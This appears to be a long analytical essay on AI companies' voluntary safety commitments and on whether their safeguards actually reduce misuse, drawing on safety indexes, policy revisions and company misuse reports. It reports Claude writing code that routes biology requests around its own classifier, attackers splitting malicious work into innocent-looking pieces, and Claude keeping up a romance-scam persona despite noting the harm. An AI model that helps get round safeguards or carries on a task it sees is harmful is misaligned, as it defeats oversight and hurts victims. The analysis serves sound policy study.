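The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, regularly grades AI companies on safety. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied mostly on public policies, research and news reports, and a survey that five of the companies completed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades.

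The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to stop development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". All four companies had also agreed, in the Seoul commitments, to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. Because each company sets its own thresholds, it can raise one and still say that it is keeping the Seoul promise, though an outsider could reasonably reply that the promise has then lost most of its meaning.

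The letter grades are less useful for judging whether companies have kept their promises, because they also cover matters on which a company may have promised nothing, such as whether its research would be enough to keep a much more capable AI system under human control. The institute has long argued for strong action against catastrophic risks, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns, so another panel might have given higher grades for the same evidence. But the claim about pausing doesn't depend much on the reviewers' views, since anyone can compare an old policy with a new one.

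Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, because their customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about safeguards that the deployer has to run, but a weaker one about disclosure, since a company that publishes its weights can still describe how it tested them. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were the four companies that did not answer the institute's survey. Three of the four received failing grades. Their safeguards may have been weaker, or the reviewers may have had less evidence in their favour, and the grades don't show which.

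The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that hardly any companies were interested in taking part in the survey at first, and that it was now influencing their internal discussions. That would be a benefit, but the claim comes from the person who runs the index.

### What watchdogs notice

Companies can change a policy on their website without announcing it. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tracks such changes. In March 2025, it noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from the transparency section of its website. Anthropic responded that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section explaining how its work matched them. Wang and colleagues later praised a page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each, and suggested that other companies copy it.

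In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework in an attempt to meet the Seoul deadline. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed this date without explanation. xAI published the revised version in August.

xAI's case is more serious than Anthropic's. Anthropic removed a promise from a web page, which doesn't break the promise, and its explanation is plausible. xAI missed a deadline it had set for itself. Outsiders could establish this without access to the company or a scoring scheme, and it isn't open to interpretation.

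In April 2025, OpenAI openly changed its framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, would publicly announce any such decision, and would still keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. But OpenAI's obligation to keep its original promise now depends partly on what other companies do.

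### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

Anthropic's policy has the longest public history of any safety framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. That version also contained the wider exception for insiders who might steal the model weights, so Anthropic met a security standard it had just relaxed.

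The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do. In return, Anthropic added a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, and rules for outside reviews of those reports, including how to select reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic said these measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

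Anthropic's new promises, such as publishing risk reports, require less of the company than its old promise to pause, but outsiders can check them more easily. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a report. Outsiders could have tested the promise to pause only if Anthropic had a dangerous model before its safeguards were ready, and even then they would have had to trust the company's account of the danger. But keeping the old promise would itself have protected people, while a report protects them only if someone acts on it.

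The people who came up with these policies wanted them to create pressure inside the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of them, explains that if a company has declared it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections, its staff have a reason to build those protections urgently. This pressure is probably weaker without a firm promise to stop. A public roadmap might replace some of it, since people don't like to miss published targets.

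GovAI considers the roadmap and the risk reports valuable, but says both still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. On balance, it prefers that a company be honest about its limits rather than leave a promise on paper that it won't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July, the safety index had found weaker commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This doesn't show that they copied Anthropic, and OpenAI had added its exception for competitors ten months before Anthropic's change.

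Frequent revisions make it harder to hold a company to its word, because anyone judging whether it kept a promise must first work out which version of its policy applied at the time. The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted almost 13 months. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. Some of these revisions may be harmless corrections, and updating a policy is better than leaving mistakes in it. Anthropic also lists its versions by date, so readers can compare them.

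### Letting an outsider look inside

Outsiders can tell from public documents that a company has changed a promise, but they need to see internal evidence to judge whether its monitoring works. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, examined such evidence for part of Anthropic's risk report and published its review in October 2026. METR had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, so it was already sympathetic to this kind of reporting.

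Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was true, but it thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

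The risk report concluded that the risk was low. METR's review adds that the risk may not stay low as the models improve, even if Anthropic keeps all its present safeguards.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a problem for any score that relies on published documents. Wang and colleagues worried mostly that companies do more than they disclose, but here the undisclosed material made the company look worse.

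A reviewer who reads a finished report depends on the company to choose most of the evidence. An evaluator who works inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee, could search the monitoring logs, talk to the staff who respond to alerts, and look for cases that nobody thought to include. Such access would have helped with the mistake that left Anthropic's biology classifiers switched off on its contractors' platforms for nearly a year. Reading Anthropic's policy would not have revealed the problem, but an evaluator inside the company could have asked to see the classifier results for each platform.

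A company can withdraw inside access, and an evaluator who expects to be invited back may soften the criticism. Confidentiality rules may also prevent the evaluator from publishing the most important findings. An evaluator can reduce these problems by agreeing with the company in advance that it may remove security details from the published review but may not change the conclusions.

### Which wording makes a promise checkable

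Outsiders could most easily check promises that had a date and a visible result. Anyone could see that xAI had missed its own deadline, but people can disagree about whether a company has "empowered" its safety team. Wang and colleagues recommend that a promise state both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had reached it. In the White House commitment on weights, "limiting access" to people who need it comes close to this standard, because an auditor could check whether each person with access needs it for their job. "Invest in cybersecurity" is harder to check because it doesn't specify how much investment is enough.

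Words such as "where appropriate" weaken a promise most when the company itself decides what is appropriate. Some flexibility is reasonable, because testing a small translation model for weapons knowledge would be a waste of time. But the signers could have written the exception into the promise. Instead of supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate", the developers in Paris could have promised that before releasing any model more capable than its current best, each company would give an evaluator approved by a national authority at least four weeks of access, and would publish the evaluator's conclusions within 30 days of the release. The public could then see whether a company had missed a deadline or refused to comply.

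A precise promise has drawbacks too. A company can keep a promise to give an evaluator four weeks of access and still make sure that the evaluator learns very little. A test that made sense in 2024 may also be useless by 2026. Companies will therefore need to revise their promises, but they can say in advance how they will do it. If Anthropic had promised 90 days' notice before weakening any security standard, widening its exception for insiders in the same month that it activated the standard would have broken that promise.

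## Do voluntary safeguards reduce misuse?

A safeguard reduces misuse only if less harm occurs with it than would have occurred without it. A company can keep all its promises about safeguards without reducing the harm people do with AI, because the people it turns away may find the same help elsewhere. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a safeguard, so they have to estimate it from a comparison. They might give similar people different tools, or count the same kind of harm before and after a company changes its rules.

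### Why blocked requests and banned accounts don't show this

Companies mostly publish counts of their own actions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025. Many of these accounts may have had nothing to do with serious harm, because Anthropic can ban people for breaking any of its rules, including its rule against using Claude from unsupported countries.

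The total also counts accounts rather than people. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Banning those accounts adds 29 to the total, but the person can open another, and Anthropic expects further attempts.

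The number of blocked requests is not a reliable measure of whether a safeguard reduces misuse. If a classifier blocks 10,000 requests one month and 20,000 the next, attackers may be trying harder, or the company may have made the classifier stricter, so that it blocks more legitimate questions from chemistry students. Some of the requests will come from one person rewording the same question. A very low count could mean that the safeguard is so strong that criminals have stopped trying, or that it misses nearly all harmful requests.

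Even when a safeguard is right to block a request, the company usually doesn't know what the person did next. A fraudster who can't get a scam text from one model can write it himself, reuse an old one or ask another company's model. Switching to another model or tool that will do the job is called substitution, and a safeguard's value depends heavily on how often blocked users do it.

### How much misuse does a block prevent?

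Suppose people make 100 attempts to misuse AI, all of which would succeed if no company had safeguards. Seventy of the attempts go to models with safeguards, which block 90% of them, or 63. If 60% of the blocked users succeed elsewhere, the other 40%, or about 25 people, give up or fail. Total misuse falls by about 25%:

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.252

These figures are illustrative. The most important one, the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere, is also the hardest to measure.

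| Blocked users who succeed elsewhere | Fall in total misuse |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 90% | 6% |
| All | 0% |

The companies could report that they block 90% of harmful requests in every row of this table. If 60% of blocked users succeed elsewhere, that block rate reduces misuse by 25%, and raising it to 99% would reduce misuse by only 28%. Lowering the share who succeed elsewhere to 40% instead would reduce misuse by 38%. Once a company's safeguards are fairly good, it may therefore prevent more harm by getting competitors to adopt similar ones than by improving its own.

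The calculation unrealistically treats every success as equally harmful. People who have to use a weaker model may get less done, and if they cause only half as much harm as they would have with the stronger one, total harm falls by 44% instead of 25%. But people who keep looking for another tool are probably more determined than those who give up, and they may account for most of the harm. In that case, a 25% fall in successes could reduce harm by much less than 25%.

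### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups' results probably comes from the tools they used.

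The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

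In this trial, Hong and colleagues compared people using models whose safety classifiers were switched off with people using no models, so it did not test safeguards. Testing them would require another group whose models had the classifiers on.

The result still puts a rough limit on what safeguards could have achieved for these participants, because a safeguard can only remove help the model would have given. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 1.4 is right, a safeguard that removed all of this help would reduce the success rate by about 30%, assuming nobody found another model. If the true figure is 2.62, the reduction would be about 62%. If it is 0.74, the models made people less likely to succeed, and blocking them would have raised the success rate.

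The range is this wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

A trial of safeguards would probably have to detect an even smaller difference. By a standard calculation, it would need about 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 9% to 6%. Few organisations could afford to run a laboratory for that many novices for eight weeks.

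The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this about its current ones. Trained scientists might also have got more help from the same models than the participants, since they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

### Millions of images from one chatbot

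For sexual images of real people, the best evidence comes from a company whose safeguards were much weaker than its main competitors'. On 29 December 2025, users of the social network X became able to alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. This took nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

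The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, separately estimated how many sexualised images Grok made in the 11 days up to 8 January. With the help of an AI system, it sorted a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which would mean a total of about 3 million, or 190 a minute. Almost two million of these showed women and almost 25,000 showed children, according to a report carried by Newswav.

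heise online's *Analyses* presents the two totals as a range of 1.8 to 3 million. They are closer than they look, because the lower one covers only women and a shorter period. With a sample of 20,000, chance alone would move the CCDH's total by only about 30,000 images either way. Its definition of "sexualised" matters much more, because it includes people in underwear or swimwear. A woman who asked Grok to show her in a new bikini would have added to the count. The total is therefore not a count of victims, although there were clearly a great many.

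ChatGPT and Gemini could also edit photographs at the time, and specialised "nudify" apps and open-weight image models were already available. Grok's millions of pictures, and the lack of a similar number from ChatGPT, don't prove that OpenAI's safeguards worked, because some of the difference comes from the products and their audiences. Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, where outsiders could count them, while ChatGPT users receive theirs privately. Grok was also built into a social network full of photographs of strangers, where a user could humiliate a woman in front of her own followers.

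The timing is better evidence than the comparison with ChatGPT. People who wanted such images could have used other tools before 29 December, but it is hard to believe that the new feature only moved existing activity to X when it produced millions of images in 11 days. Many users probably would not have looked for a specialised app, paid for it and uploaded a stranger's photograph, but were willing to type a short request under a post they were already reading. Refusing the requests of such people in the app they already use probably prevents a lot of harm.

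X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. The CCDH's count ended on 8 January, so it can't show whether either change worked. The first change would stop many casual users, but paying users could have carried on until at least 14 January.

To measure the effect of the restrictions, researchers would need daily image counts from before and after each one, for both X and other tools. If the number of sexualised images on X fell by 250,000 a day and the number made elsewhere rose by 50,000, that would suggest that about 20% of the images had moved and the restrictions had prevented the rest. But some users might have lost interest anyway, or stopped because regulators had begun to act. The restrictions also came after a global outcry, so they are weak evidence of what a company does without outside pressure.

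### What blocked users did next

Companies' own reports on misuse are the main source of evidence about what people do after a refusal or a ban. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead despite the refusal.

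The campaign got almost no attention. As of late November, none of its videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views. Similar campaigns often fail even with a model's help, so the refusal shouldn't be credited for this. For example, Anthropic found a French advertising agency that had used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response.

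A biology case from Anthropic shows substitution most clearly. In May 2026, the company's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

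Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the other companies and the authorities, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the problem as needless refusals. The research continued even though the classifier worked as intended.

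In another case, safeguards seem to have left a researcher with much less useful help. The researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been. That is the company's own assessment, and it couldn't see whether the researcher was also using another company's model.

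In three other biology cases, classifiers hindered users little or not at all. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably detect such a user's intent, and that the company should offer its most advanced biology abilities only to people it has approved.

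Other users got around refusals by breaking up the work. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, obviously malicious requests from an Iranian group building tools to spy on people in Iran. It refused less consistently when the group split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. The 90% block rate in the calculation above would be too high for an attacker like this.

Bans sometimes came too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that can monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system runs on the agency's own computers with a local model. By the time it was banned, a group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that works without Claude.

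The clearest success involved restricted access to a model rather than a model's refusal of a request. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, and at one point attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group stole several companies' keys to existing models but never reached the unreleased one.

Anthropic also reports that, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in its report involved Claude Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging because these models have the strongest safeguards. But Fable was available only for the last part of the period, after its release in June, and attackers may have found older models good enough. The report also can include only misuse that Anthropic's monitoring detected.

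### What the companies can't see

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) reports that the company banned the accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest rating of any campaign it has disrupted.

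This campaign spread further than the others but did not depend much on ChatGPT for its content. The operators used the model mainly to write reports to their superiors, though they also created some fake leaked documents with it (see also Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, on the reports). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. If ChatGPT had refused every request, the operators would have had to write their own reports, but most of the campaign could have gone ahead.

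An Iranian influence campaign used seven fake journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A company can count those articles, but it can't tell how many the group would have placed if it had written them some other way.

Monitoring did expose the Russian campaign. The operators described their work to ChatGPT, so OpenAI could inform the authorities about an operation that had not previously been linked to Russia. Counts of blocked requests leave out this benefit. It is lost when an attacker switches to a model on his own computer, because the provider can no longer see his requests. The Chinese user's reports, for example, mentioned teams that ran DeepSeek and Qwen models themselves.

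Companies see only part of each operation. Anthropic may see a campaign being planned, but once the material leaves Claude, the company has to rely on public information and other companies to follow it. OpenAI often learns about the results only from what the criminals type. In one romance scam from Cambodia, the scammers' messages suggested that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure, and the scammers had reason to exaggerate when reporting to their boss.

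Users also spread their work across several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian group that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. A Chinese studio that Anthropic banned in 2026 ran more than 20 dating apps with at least three models. Claude played most of the women and men on the apps, another model suggested replies for the human workers, and a third made the pictures, so each company could see only its own part.

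The biggest problem with using these reports as evidence is probably how the cases were selected. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Someone who gives up after being refused a phishing email will never appear in such a report, while a state agency that comes back with new accounts may be covered at length. The reports therefore make persistence look more common than it is. They also leave out everyone the companies failed to notice, so readers can't use them to work out what share of attackers safeguards stop.

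### Counting abuse images

Counts of harm avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what one company can see. AI-made images of child sexual abuse are well suited to counting because the image itself is harmful and often illegal, and organisations were already collecting reports of such material before generative AI. But the counts change for reasons that have little to do with how many images people make.

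The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports from technology companies in the United States. It received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In 2025, the number passed one million, but most of those reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it had collected to train AI models. That material may have been photographs taken years earlier rather than images made with AI. The jump therefore reflects one company's decision to scan its training data and isn't evidence of a fifteenfold rise in AI-made images.

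American law requires companies to report abuse material they find, but not to look for it. A company that starts checking its users' requests will file more reports even if its users behave as before. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to create such images in one year, and the company detects and reports 10% of them, or 100. The next year, people make only 800 attempts, but the company has a better classifier, detects half and files 400 reports. Reports have quadrupled while attempts have fallen by a fifth. If the classifier also blocked those 400 attempts, anyone judging by reports alone would mistake a large reduction in harm for a sharp increase.

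Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. This is much better evidence of a real increase, because a person judged whether each video showed abuse and the rise is too large to come from small changes in method. Video models also improved greatly over that time. But the charity's figures depend on where its analysts look, and the analysts may miss AI-made videos that are indistinguishable from real ones.

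Neither count shows what company safeguards achieved. An increase could mean that the safeguards failed, or that they worked and people switched to open-weight image models. Without safeguards on commercial products, the increase might have been larger. To measure the safeguards' effect, researchers would need to know which model made each image, but the people who make these images usually remove any identifying mark, if there was one.

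The counts can't be added together because they measure different things. The CCDH's estimate of almost 25,000 sexualised Grok images showing children uses a broad definition that includes swimwear, while the Internet Watch Foundation applies a legal standard. One report to NCMEC may contain many files, or only a typed request that never produced an image.

### Which harms and which attackers?

The evidence that safeguards reduce misuse is strongest for casual users who want sexual images of people they know or see online. These users have little skill and act on impulse, and many seem to give up when faced with a small inconvenience. The surge after Grok's new feature fits this well, though nobody has measured how many of its users would otherwise have used another tool. The case for safeguards is weaker for determined users who can run an open-weight model at home.

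In biology, the evidence differs for novices and trained researchers. The 2025 trial suggests that models gave novices at most modest help at that time, so safeguards had little help to block. No comparable trial has tested novices with current models. For trained researchers, Anthropic describes one case in which safeguards left a person with weaker models and another in which they led a group of scientists to use a competitor's models. Two cases are too few to estimate how often either outcome occurs, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

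Most of the evidence suggests that safeguards delay state agencies and organised criminals and create extra work for them, but seldom end their operations. These groups have money for new accounts, staff to reword requests and often a model of their own. Delay can still be valuable if it gives a victim time to repair a flaw, but the reports rarely give its length. When they do, the delay can be short, as with the biology platform that was back within days.

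There is almost no evidence that voluntary safeguards reduce ordinary fraud. In the dating-app case, Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where it had noted the harm in its reasoning. The apps had reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Police and banks count fraud losses, but they usually can't tell whether a criminal used AI, let alone whether one company's refusal made the criminal give up on a victim.

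There is no good evidence on people who plan violence alone and give up after an AI model refuses to help. An attack that never happens doesn't appear in crime statistics, and the company sees only that the conversation ended. Many of these people would never have acted anyway.

AI companies could fill many of these gaps with data they already have. They could follow a sample of accounts after a correct refusal and publish how many people reworded the request, how many moved on to something harmless and how many never came back. They could also measure some of the switching between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already share tips about repeat offenders, and one from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya. Each company could check for a sample of the other's banned users, with an independent party matching the records to protect innocent people. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people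 banned by one company turned up at the other within a month and succeeded in misusing its model. At least 20% of those banned would have found a substitute, and the true share would be higher, because neither company can see who downloaded an open model instead.

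## Why would a company hold back without a law, and when does it stop?

Safeguards cost a company money whether or not they reduce misuse. Classifiers use computing power, false positives annoy customers, and a delayed model earns nothing while competitors sell theirs. Companies accept some of these costs even when no law requires it, because carelessness can also cost them money.

### What carelessness can cost

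Even without a law about AI, a court can make a company pay damages if it failed to take reasonable care and its product hurt somebody. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that new laws should add to this liability and not replace it. Mowshowitz calls liability "a vital tool" but doesn't think it is enough on its own, partly because victims need to know whom to sue, and someone who loses money to a scam text rarely does.

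A company can also reduce its liability without reducing harm. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the American chemical industry, King and Lenox (2000) point out that a company accused of negligence could cite its membership of a voluntary scheme as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

Customers will pay for safeguards that protect them. A bank wants an assistant that doesn't leak the bank's files, but it gains little when the same model refuses to help someone defraud strangers. Customers sometimes oppose safeguards, as when businesses got Anthropic to drop its data storage requirement.

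A company's reputation depends partly on its competitors. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A careful company may therefore want its industry to adopt safeguards, so that a competitor's accident doesn't lead to strict rules for everyone.

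Voluntary promises can also persuade a government not to regulate. American electric utilities opposed rules on toxic coal ash and relied on a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) cites this case as a warning against leaving an industry to regulate itself.

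AI companies try to shape laws as well as avoid them. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wasn't sure the bill would be better than passing nothing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, says that in 2024 Anthropic refused to back a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. Amodei has since said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

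Employees who care about safety can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave, because losing staff is expensive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and competitors offer top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But managers can still ignore these employees. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

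Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market open after the company announced its training delay, according to Nolan. One morning's share price is weak evidence, though, and a longer delay might have worried shareholders more.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have each finished a model whose safeguards need another three months of work. Each can hold back or ship now. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, in money or anything else it values. A company that ships alone takes the other's customers and gets 4, while its rival gets 0. If both ship, neither gains an advantage, and each gets 1.

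| Company A | Company B | A's payoff | A's payoff with a penalty of 2 for shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Ships | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Ships | 0 | 0 |
| Ships | Ships | 1 | −1 |

Without a penalty, A does better by shipping, whether or not B ships. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B ships. B faces the same choice, so both ship and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

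If shipping carries an expected penalty of 2, A does better by holding back, whatever B does. In this game, any expected penalty above 1 would be enough. An expected penalty is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 20 is an expected penalty of 2. But if A thinks the chance of that loss is only 1%, the expected penalty is 0.2, and A ships.

Even without a new law, courts can award damages against a company, insurers can raise its premiums, customers can cancel contracts and staff can resign. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could also be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

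These penalties don't affect all companies equally, so the least careful company can gain the most. If A's customers and staff would punish it for a careless launch but B's wouldn't, A holds back and gets 0, while B ships and gets 4.

An industry association could in principle punish both, but competition law limits the penalties that rivals may impose on each other. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

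Companies can sometimes hold back without any outside penalty if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose each holds back until the other ships, and ships every time after that. If a company that ships first gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, holding back is worthwhile when the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This works only if each company can see what the other does. It also fails if a company believes the next model will decide the race, because then it has no later rounds to lose.

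### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei argues that a careful company can change what its competitors find profitable. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the game, losing those recruits would be a penalty for carelessness. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

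He concedes that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading the field speeds up the whole field. By September 2026, he no longer thought investing in safety was enough. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors, and he wanted companies to slow down together.

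Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but worries that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, and that this could mislead its competitors. His main objection is that competitors follow Anthropic both in improving safety practices and in racing to build AI far more capable than people. If even Anthropic's practices are inadequate, as he believes, the safety improvements don't justify the race.

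Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that Anthropic's proposals all benefit the company and that it can revise them when they get in its way. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, as some supervisors do in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He expects that an evaluator paid a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. If the evaluator is paid as much as they are, he thinks the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors.

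Joe Benton, a former Anthropic safety researcher, said he left because development was moving faster than work on safety and transparency, according to Lawson (2026), in *Former Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Race Could Become ‘Uncontrollable’*. Jacob Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it took safety more seriously, but he resigned a few months later, in September 2026. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026) describes the situation he saw as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company fears that if it slows down, a less careful one will take the lead. He wants the leading American companies to agree on a pace.

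In an open letter published on 1 December, Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, argued that the company's staff believe only Anthropic will take the right precautions (summarised in Faisal (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). In his view, this belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify, and the reason becomes stronger the worse they think of OpenAI.

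This belief can change the outcome of the game. Suppose A thinks B is reckless and would endanger everyone if it took the lead. A might then assign a value of −3 instead of 0 to holding back while B ships. With the penalty of 2, A still prefers to hold back if B does, since 3 is better than 2. But if B ships, A now prefers to ship as well, since −1 is better than −3. If both companies think this way, each does whatever it expects the other to do, and a penalty that was large enough before no longer guarantees restraint.

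As a remedy, Zarkesh proposes that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman talk directly. He praises OpenAI because in November it published closely guarded data on its models' training without any assurance that competitors would do the same.

### What competitors copied

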